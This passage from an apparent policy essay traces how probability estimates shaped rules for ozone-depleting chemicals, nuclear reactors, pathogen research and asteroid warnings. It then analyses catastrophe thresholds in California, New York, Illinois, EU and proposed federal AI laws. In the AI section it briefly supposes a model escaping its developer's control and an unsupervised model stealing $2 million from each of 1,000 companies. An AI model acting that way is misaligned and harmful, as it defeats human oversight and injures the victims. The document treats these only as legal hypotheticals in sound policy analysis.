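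The administration had also adopted its negotiating aims, including a freeze and possible cuts of up to 95%, in November 1986, six months before the economists wrote their memo. On the day of the meeting, the Council on Environmental Quality warned that it was "quite late for a reversal". So the estimate probably helped officials defend an existing policy against colleagues who wanted to weaken it, and is less likely to have prompted the policy.

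They also had reasons to hold firm that did not depend on the economists' ratio. An environmental group had won a court order requiring the EPA to publish a proposed decision on new CFC rules by December 1987, and the Clean Air Act set a low threshold for action. If the United States had to regulate anyway, a treaty would stop foreign producers from gaining an advantage. The Senate had also voted 80 to 2 for an aggressive position.

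The EPA's own *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) is better known, but it appeared in August 1988, eleven months after the signing, too late to explain the decision. It projected that without controls, ozone would fall by at least half by the end of the twenty-first century, causing about 3.7 million additional skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075. In January 1987 *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #6*, an activist newsletter from the Environmental Research Foundation, had reported an EPA forecast of 800,000 deaths. The agency's projections were clearly sensitive to their assumptions, but regulation passed the cost-benefit test under nearly all of them.

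Sunstein uses EPA figures to compare the Protocol with action by the United States alone.

| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |

If the United States had acted alone, its benefits would have been about 65 times its costs. Its cuts would barely have changed the ozone layer of 2100, but they would have delayed the loss and protected people living in the meantime. With the treaty, the ratio rose to 170. On these figures, it was worthwhile for the United States to cut its emissions even if no other country did, but it gained a great deal if others joined.

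### Why DuPont changed its mind

In the mid-1970s DuPont had about half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". It also asked for a delay of two or three years while scientists investigated, and a spokesman warned that industries linked to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. DuPont and other companies spent between $3 million and $5 million on research into the theory of ozone loss.

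When the Academy's forecast reached 16% and the EPA proposed wider limits, DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against them. After the forecast fell, DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. Its chemists had already identified several, but some were toxic and the rest cost too much to compete with CFCs.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reassessed how much ozone would be lost. They used models like those in a recent international assessment but assumed that CFC production would keep growing, as it had since the drop caused by the aerosol ban. Almost every scenario then showed a significant loss of ozone. The Academy's estimate of a 2–4% loss had assumed constant emissions, so both estimates could be right. DuPont's managers accepted their scientists' advice that production should not rise further, and in September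 the company publicly supported international limits.

DuPont still opposed faster action. *Du Pont*, a paper by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes a letter that the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, sent to senators on 4 March 1988. Heckert repeated the company's old promise but wrote that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, set up by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended ending CFC production, senior managers agreed within a week, and DuPont announced the decision on 24 March.

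DuPont attributed the decision to science, and one of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. The timing partly supports this account, since the company's costs, products and competitors had hardly changed in the twenty days after Heckert's letter. But the new information was a measurement of ozone already lost. Years of forecasts, including the EPA's estimates of deaths, had not led the company to give up CFCs.

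Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on what happened in 1986. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices had been flat for over a decade. Substitutes were hard to make, so a few large companies could expect to sell them at five to ten times the price of CFCs. But customers would not pay that much while CFCs were available. DuPont therefore needed a limit on CFCs to create a market for their replacements, and the limit had to be international or foreign producers would undercut the company. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, later reported a DuPont manager as saying that companies in this industry make their money at the start and the end of a product's life.

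DuPont had cut its research into substitutes for lack of a market, and in 1986 the industry still thought they were about five years away, although European competitors suspected that DuPont had secretly developed them and wanted a treaty to get rid of the old products. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) notes that the CFC patents had run out in the 1940s, so patent expiry doesn't explain DuPont's support for a treaty either. Profits were also not assured. Electronics companies switched to washing circuit boards with water, Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs, and regulators later restricted some of the substitutes.

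The prospect of regulation affected DuPont more directly. In 1986, Steed and the director of the Alliance believed the US would impose strict rules unless industry acted first. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition and the EPA was pressing for ten, so a 50% cut under an international treaty was the milder option. In 1988, DuPont's managers also knew that the panel's findings would lead to tighter rules, and its head of external affairs wanted the company to get the credit for moving first.

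Much less evidence supports liability as a cause. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not mention fear of lawsuits among the company's reasons. Skin cancer also occurs when the ozone layer is intact, and a patient would have struggled to link a tumour to one manufacturer's gas.

Around 1980, forecasts of ozone loss were high and regulation was a real threat, but DuPont resisted. A few years later it knew of several substitutes for CFCs, but shelved them because the forecasts had fallen and the threat of regulation had receded. By 1986 its own scientists predicted serious losses, regulators were pressing again and its CFC business had become unprofitable. Maxwell and Briscoe think that the science, the politics and the economics were all necessary for DuPont to change course. This history is consistent with their view, though one company's record cannot show that a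 different combination would have failed.

### Three explanations of the Protocol

The political scientist Peter Haas attributes the Protocol largely to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and a commitment to solving it. Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials at the EPA, the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme agreed early on that CFCs were dangerous and kept pressing the issue. His account explains why the treaty process continued despite the low estimates of ozone loss in the early 1980s, and why the United States opened by demanding cuts of up to 95%. It explains Britain's position less well, since British scientists discovered the Antarctic hole but their government continued to side with Imperial Chemical Industries. Experts may need allies in government before their agreement has much effect.

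Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, emphasises organised assessments, in which many scientists review the evidence together and publish a joint judgement. Individual studies disagreed, and each government could cite the one it preferred until the international review of 1985–86, led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, made this harder. After 1987, panels of industrial experts jointly assessed substitutes, showing governments which uses of CFCs they could end and how soon. Parson's explanation fits the timing best. DuPont's scientists adopted the assessment's approach in 1986, and the company gave up CFCs within days of another joint report. But the assessments did not specify a 50% cut. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, Parson attributes the 50% cut mainly to a group of activist American officials who took an extreme position and held to it.

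Sunstein argues that governments acted on national costs and benefits. The United States expected enormous gains at little expense, Britain feared for its exports, and developing countries wanted money and extra time. He doesn't claim that every government did a formal calculation, because an informal sense that the danger was serious and the remedy cheap could have the same effect. European governments are harder for him to explain, since Europeans had as much reason as Americans to fear skin cancer, and he allows that they may have misjudged their own interests. The lawyer Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein's article, questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable at all.

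The three accounts partly describe different stages of one process. The White House economists needed the EPA's forecast of deaths to calculate a ratio, and the EPA needed the atmospheric scientists' work to make that forecast. Later events also involved all three. In 1990, after DuPont had shown that it thought substitutes were practical, governments agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries. The Los Angeles Times article *Ozone Loss Figures Sharply Raised; 200,000 More Deaths Likely* reported new measurements showing that the United States had lost 4 to 5% of its ozone, not the 1 to 3% found earlier. DuPont executives urged the EPA in 1991 to speed up the timetable, and President George Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995.

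Climate change offers a rough test of which factor mattered most. When governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, climate scientists already had a strong international network and had published two large joint assessments, but the United States refused to ratify the protocol. Prominent economic studies suggested that it would cost Americans far more than they gained, and the Senate had opposed such a treaty by 95 votes to 0. The comparison favours Sunstein's explanation over the other two, although the treaties also differed in how well governments could enforce them and in what they required of developing countries.

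## How probability estimates became rules for reactors, pathogen research and asteroids

The Montreal Protocol limited how much CFC a country could produce without specifying an acceptable number of skin cancers. American nuclear regulators stated an acceptable level of risk in 1986. By then they had spent thirty years trying to estimate the probability of a reactor accident, and had publicly disavowed their best-known estimate.

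### The worst case of 1957

American companies that wanted to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s feared that a single accident could bankrupt them. Insurers offered $60 million of cover for each reactor, an unprecedented amount, and the companies wanted the government to cover losses beyond that. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate the possible losses. The AEC published the estimate in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. In its worst case, a reactor about thirty miles from a large city released half of its fission products, the radioactive fragments of split uranium atoms. This might kill nobody in favourable weather, but in the worst conditions it would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and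 cause about $7 billion of property damage.

That September the Price-Anderson Act limited total liability for one accident to $560 million, or 8% of the worst-case damage. The government would pay $500 million of that. According to *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, an official history, a congressional staff director named James Ramey proposed the $500 million in spring 1956 because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Senator Clinton Anderson accepted it as an amount that would not alarm colleagues worried about the budget, and asked for a full study of accident damage only in July. These dates do not support the claim in *Accidents and Bookies*, a legal commentary, that Congress acted because the losses in WASH-740 were so large.

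The AEC had wanted no limit, arguing that nobody could estimate the losses. WASH-740 supported its position, since the researchers refused to give an upper bound on the damage, but Congress kept the $500 million limit. General Electric had testified that it would stop work on a reactor in Illinois without the law, which was probably a stronger reason to pass the bill than anything in the report. Chet Holifield, the only committee member who voted against the bill, cited WASH-740, but the House ignored him.

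The report also tried to say how likely the worst case was. Some of the experts whom the researchers consulted refused to answer, either because they thought the calculation impossible or because a number would suggest more knowledge than they had. The others put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. Using the most pessimistic answer and 3,000 deaths per accident, the researchers calculated the toll from a hundred reactors as

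100 × 0.00001 × 3,000 = 3 deaths a year

or about one chance in 50 million for each American, compared with one in 5,000 for a car accident. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the 3,400 deaths and not the three. Time later judged that this example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument.

### Event trees and fault trees

The AEC could not retract its worst-case estimate, so it wanted a credible probability to go with it. No reactor of the relevant kind had suffered a major accident, but pumps and valves failed fairly often, so engineers could try to calculate the chance of a disaster from the failure rates of the parts.

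They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and traces what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme.

Take an invented reactor in which a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation. The emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both draw water through a single valve. Each pump fails one time in 100 and the valve one time in 1,000. The fault tree gives the chance that emergency cooling fails:

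0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011

The event tree combines this with the burst pipe:

0.001 × 0.0011 ≈ 1.1 core melts per million years

If the containment building around the reactor fails in one melt out of ten, a large release occurs about once in nine million years.

The valve accounts for ten elevenths of the risk. A third pump would hardly reduce it, but a second valve beside the first would cut it to about one eleventh. This comparison holds even if pipes burst ten times as often as the engineers think, because the error affects every option equally. The method is therefore better for ranking improvements than for measuring total risk.

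The calculation also assumes that the pumps fail independently. If both depend on one electrical cable, which has a one in 500 chance of being out when they are needed, the chance of losing emergency cooling rises from 0.0011 to about 0.0031. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a dispute, rooted in such shared causes, over whether a reactor might fail to shut down in an emergency. General Electric put the chance of this at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. An adviser who warned of the danger had allowed for shared causes, and a shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany.

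### The *Reactor Safety Study*

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to apply the method to whole power stations. Wellock, the historian of the agency that now regulates reactors, shows that the AEC's leaders wanted a particular result. Its general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740. Ramey, by then a commissioner, had it compare nuclear power with everyday dangers. Congress broke up the AEC before the study was finished, and a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. Unlike the AEC, the new agency had no duty to promote the industry. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

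| Accident at one reactor | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 deaths, the largest value reported | 1 in a billion |

The worst case was almost as deadly as the one in WASH-740, but it now came with a very small probability. The executive summary said that a hundred reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was, which was the kind of comparison Ramey wanted.

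That comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. By the study's figures, an accident with a one in a million chance would also cause 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,100 over thirty years. Doctors could hardly detect these among the 17,000 cases expected each year in the same population.

The core melt figure surprised the study's sponsors. Experts had long talked of a one-in-a-million chance, but Rasmussen's team found that it was fifty times higher. The main danger came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once, rather than from the huge pipe break that regulators had concentrated on.

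Congress used the study when it renewed the Price-Anderson Act. In 1974 both houses passed bills to extend the act but reserved the right to cancel the extension if the final report found the chance of a major accident too high. *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* (1990) recounts that President Ford refused to sign a law with that condition, and that Congress passed the extension again after the report came out. The report more likely made it easier for members to approve an extension they already favoured than persuaded them to approve it, because Congress never said what chance would be too high and its members had already voted for renewal once.

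Critics objected that the summary compared well-measured risks, such as air crashes, with very uncertain calculations. After Congressman Morris Udall complained, the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure the study had greatly understated its margin of error, which it gave as a factor of five either way. Failure data were often scarce, and the study team had no good way to quantify the risk of several parts failing from the same cause. The reviewers also thought the summary made reactors look safer than the full report justified.

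On 18 January 1979 the commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress a statement accepting these findings. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Days later, *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, called this a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear energy. But the commission also supported wider use of the method in its statement. It told its staff they could use the study to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any decision.

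### From Three Mile Island to the safety goals

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, among the most important. The containment building held, and officials concluded that little radiation got out.

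Wellock argues that the accident restored the study's reputation. That is true of its ranking of dangers, but less clearly true of its estimate of the total risk. American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so at the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one having happened was only about 2%. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it gives some reason to think the estimate was too low, or at least that the reviewers had been right about the margin of error.

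A presidential commission on the accident recommended that the regulator set safety goals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed some in 1982, began a two-year trial in 1983 and adopted the final version in 1986. In words, the goals say that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life and health, and that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission measures progress towards them with two limits:

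- For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of death from cancer caused by its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from cancer from all other causes.

The *Reactor Safety Study* put an American's yearly chance of dying in an accident at about one in 1,600, which makes the first limit one in 1.6 million. Its estimate of the risk to people living near reactors was one in five billion, some 3,000 times lower, so the plants would have met the limit even if that estimate was far too low.

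Neither limit is easy to apply to a particular plant, because the calculation has to estimate how much radiation would enter people's bodies. Engineers mostly use a simpler test, that severe core damage should occur no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. For a hundred reactors, that allows one such accident a century on average. Those reactors would have to run for about 300 years without core damage to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below the limit, so the regulator depends on fault trees to judge whether a plant complies. In 1998 its advisory committee wanted to make limiting core damage a fundamental goal, according to a June 2000 paper by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

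The goals influence decisions indirectly, since they are not regulations and a plant doesn't lose its licence for missing one. They matter most when the commission considers making owners add equipment to existing plants and weighs the gain in safety against the cost. It can insist on this calculation because nobody may run a reactor without its licence. In 1988 it asked every plant owner to look for weak points that could lead to a severe accident. The owners had years of records on their pumps and valves, and they responded with studies modelled on Rasmussen's. These studies could also benefit them by showing that a costly requirement did little for safety.

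### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Biologists have no comparable record of failures from which to estimate risk. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The teams hoped to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, but critics feared that the altered virus would escape from a lab and cause one.

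In October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier in mammals or more easily transmitted between them through the air. The pause followed incidents in which American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox.

The estimates of the danger that scientists had published were too far apart to be of much help. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who favoured a moratorium, used records of past laboratory infections to estimate that a laboratory working on such a virus had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, multiplied together the protection he expected from each of his laboratory's precautions and arrived at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Even the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's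 range is about three million times higher than Fouchier's figure. His method has the same weakness as General Electric's figure for shutdown failures, because one careless or frightened worker can defeat several precautions.

The National Institutes of Health commissioned a study of risks and benefits from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which delivered a report of more than 1,000 pages in 2016. The firm concluded that it could not predict how often accidents would infect laboratory workers, because too little was known about how often they make mistakes. It mostly calculated how much riskier a modified virus would be than its natural relative. The nuclear regulator had considered this kind of comparison reasonable in 1979, and it helped a federal advisory board conclude that only a small part of the research needed extra oversight.

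The Department of Health and Human Services ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework for reviewing proposals. Reviewers had to judge, among other things, whether the likely benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work as well. The framework set no maximum probability for those risks, so two panels could reasonably disagree about the same proposal. It also applied only to research the department was considering funding. A private company could carry on without a review, although it would have needed a licence to run a nuclear power station.

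On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. He also suspended such research in the United States until officials had written a stricter policy, and gave them 120 days to write it. The order sets no acceptable probability either. In explaining it, the White House cited experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where Covid-19 first appeared. Whether a laboratory accident caused the pandemic is still disputed, but the suspicion that one did seems to have changed the policy more than ten years of risk estimates.

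### Asteroids

Astronomers can count the asteroids that might hit Earth. In 1998, under pressure from Congress, NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which could cause a global disaster, within ten years. It reached that target a few years late. In 2003 a NASA team estimated how often smaller asteroids strike, how many people they would kill and what it would cost to look for them. It recommended finding 90% of those wider than 140 metres, which would remove most of the remaining risk from asteroids under a kilometre. Congress made this target law in 2005, with a deadline of 2020. No industry stood to lose from the search, so nobody had a reason to hire experts to dispute the estimates.

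The response to a particular asteroid also starts at a set probability. An international network of observatories issues a warning when an object wider than about 10 metres has a chance of 1% or more of hitting the Earth. Asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered in December 2024, passed that level the next month. It was probably about 60 metres wide, enough to devastate a city, and the possible impact date was 22 December 2032. On 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance of impact at 3.1%, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, but six days later it had lowered the estimate to 0.004%.

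A simplified example shows why this rise and fall is normal. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere on a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3%. Better observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid's path has not changed. Further observations will usually shorten the line until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance drops to almost zero.

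Space agencies responded to 2024 YR4 by observing it more closely, including with the James Webb Space Telescope, and by discussing what a mission to deflect it would involve. The observations cost little and the possible impact was nearly eight years away, so they could wait for a better estimate before committing to anything expensive. Because they had agreed on the 1% limit in advance, nobody had to argue in January 2025 about whether the risk was large enough to announce.

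Congress has been less successful with the 140-metre target. By the 2020 deadline, astronomers had found fewer than half of those asteroids, and NASA did not commit to building a space telescope for the search until 2022. The law set the target without providing the money to meet it. The target was easy to adopt because no one opposed it, but few people defended it when NASA's budget was short, and no one lost a licence for missing the deadline.

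## What AI laws take from catastrophe estimates

California, New York and Illinois have each set a severity threshold for AI catastrophes of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Their laws give no figure for how probable such an event must be, only the words "foreseeable and material". Developers decide what those words mean in practice, though a court could overrule them. AI law has no counterpart to the 1% chance of impact that triggers an asteroid warning, or to the limit for nuclear reactors of one severe core accident in 10,000 reactor-years.

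### The state laws

The other two states now use the definition from California's SB 53, the text of which is in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). The definition counts only harm from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

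The definition excludes some harms large enough to meet its numerical thresholds. Suppose a model running without supervision takes $2 million from each of 1,000 companies. The total is $2 billion, but if each theft is a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage either. The act also excludes harm from information people can easily find elsewhere, unless the other source is an AI model. The baseline for marginal risk is in effect a world without such models, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one.

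The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining which capabilities it would treat as a sign of catastrophic risk and what safeguards it would then apply. It must also summarise its risk assessment when it releases a new model, and it may not mislead the public about the risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

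SB 53 does not forbid developers to release dangerous models. A company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, but it writes that framework and can do so without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Making such an estimate creates some legal exposure. If a company's staff put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and the company told the public that the risk was negligible, the attorney general could call the statement misleading. That case would be harder to make against a company that had never made an estimate.

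New York's version, the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Only Illinois requires an audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and how well its internal controls work, but does not have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

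In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who check AI systems. Under SB 813, the state approves "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess the risks of an AI system and explain the metrics they use. Developers do not have to hire one (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), and the bill's sponsor called it a "voluntary flexible framework" (the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A developer sued over harm could cite such an audit in court, though the audit would not settle the case. Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state AI law from 2029, and they will have to explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate (CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026).

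| Text | Size of harm | Probability | Who judges the risk | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer | Publication and reporting duties; fines up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | The developer | Similar duties; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
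| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | The developer | Similar duties plus yearly audits; fines as in New York |
| California SB 813 | None | None | An approved verifier, if a developer hires one | No duty on developers |
| California AB 1405 | None | None | Not covered | Auditors must register |
| EU code of practice | None | None | The developer | The developer decides whether to proceed |

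The three laws that define a catastrophe give numbers for its severity but describe its probability only in words. SB 813 and AB 1405 do neither, and none of the six texts contains a numerical probability.

### Where the severity thresholds came from

The severity figures seem to come more from negotiation than from any estimate. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. An early version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators later halved the casualty figure but kept the $1 billion. If the two figures are meant to represent equally serious harm, that change doubled the implied value of each casualty from $10 million to $20 million. New evidence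 about AI seems unlikely to explain the change. The $500 million of government cover for reactor accidents had a similar origin.

New York also changed its threshold. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* gives the earlier one as harm to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. That version would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment removed this ban, leaving a law about disclosure, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

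The bills also used different words for probability. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the earlier New York bill applied only where harm was a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, a narrower standard than California's. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly referred to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk". These phrases differ in strength, but nobody can quantify the difference.

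In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom accepted that California might have to act alone but insisted that any rules be "based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they would be used in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might be just as harmful. He wanted analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but did not ask for a probability of catastrophe.

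He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 was an attempt to turn those recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The act's findings cite the report and testimony to the legislature, but no survey, forecast or calculated probability. The demand for evidence thus led to a law that collects it, by requiring state officials to publish a yearly summary of serious incidents, starting in 2027. Officials must also recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. They don't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so "foreseeable and material" may stay as vague as it is now.

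### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but sets no acceptable level of either for the most advanced general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) partly filled this gap in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the law, they describe the code as a voluntary tool developers can use to comply with the Act.

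The code requires more analysis than the American state laws do. Developers that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. Under the fourth commitment, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must specify what would make a risk acceptable and use those criteria to decide whether to develop, release or use the model. They can give the estimate as a range of percentages, but a label such as "moderate" would also satisfy the code.

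CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers choose the level of risk they will accept, but must set measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what the model can do. Setting the tiers in advance makes it harder to relax the standard when a valuable model is ready for release. This partly follows the procedure Kent wanted for particle colliders, but the developer alone chooses the limit. One company could accept a yearly risk of one in 100 and another a risk of one in 100,000, and both could comply.

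### How much depends on the missing number

Suppose that ten frontier models are in use and that each has the same yearly probability, *p*, of contributing to an incident above the American severity threshold. Suppose also that the risks are independent and stay constant. Ten models over ten years make 100 model-years, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

Officials could set the threshold for a "material" yearly risk at different levels. The table shows the result for four possible thresholds, assuming every model's risk is just below the threshold.

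| Lowest yearly risk that counts as material | Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

A developer could adopt any of these readings and still follow the law faithfully. With a threshold of one in 100, the state would probably have a catastrophe within the decade from a risk that no one had been required to assess. With a threshold of one in 10,000, it probably would not, but companies might have to prepare for dozens of remote dangers. Legislators did settle whether to set the casualty threshold at 50 or 100, but that choice matters much less.

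A single probability cut-off would also treat small and large catastrophes alike. A cut-off of 1% a year would cover a model with a 2% yearly chance of killing 60 people but not one with a 0.5% yearly chance of killing a million, even though the expected harm is 1.2 deaths a year from the first and 5,000 from the second.

Judges could avoid this by reading "material" to depend on severity as well. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach to securities law in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), holding that whether news of a possible merger is material to investors depends on both the merger's probability and its importance to the company. Under that test, a 0.5% chance of a million deaths would surely be material. But a California court would not have to apply the test to AI, and if it did, it would need a credible estimate of the probability.

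### Bills before Congress

Several federal proposals would let the government stop a model, so the meaning of their probability words matters more than it does in the state laws. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The draft uses California's severity threshold, covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control, and requires the risk to be foreseeable and near-term. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also override some state laws.

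| Proposal | Size of harm | Probability | Who decides | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | Foreseeable and near-term | A federal judge | A halt to the model's release or use |
| FRONTIER Act | "Catastrophic" | "Imminent" | The Secretary of Commerce | An emergency order to suspend or restrict a model |
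| Senate duty-of-care draft | Catastrophic | Unpublished | The government, with a right to challenge it in court | A block on release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Destruction of humanity or loss of human control | None | A new federal department | A permanent ban; up to 20 years in prison |

The study of AI-enabled epidemics shows what a judge might face under Anthropic's draft. Its median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% for AI that could match leading virologists. With more than 100,000 deaths in each such epidemic, the increase is worth at least

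0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year

but there would still be a 98.5% chance of no such epidemic in any particular year. One judge might think that a fivefold increase in the risk of a mass-casualty event was reason enough to stop a model. Another might think that "near-term" refers to harm that is likely to happen soon, and refuse. Extinction surveys, with their distant or missing end dates, would be of even less use to the department's lawyers.

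The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary would not need a judge's permission, so one official's reading of "imminent" could decide whether a model is suspended, at least at first.

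Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a broader measure that would give companies a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The senators had released no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. American courts often judge due care by weighing the cost of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. A duty of care could therefore bring probability estimates into court even if the statute contained none, and expert witnesses on each side could defend different numbers.

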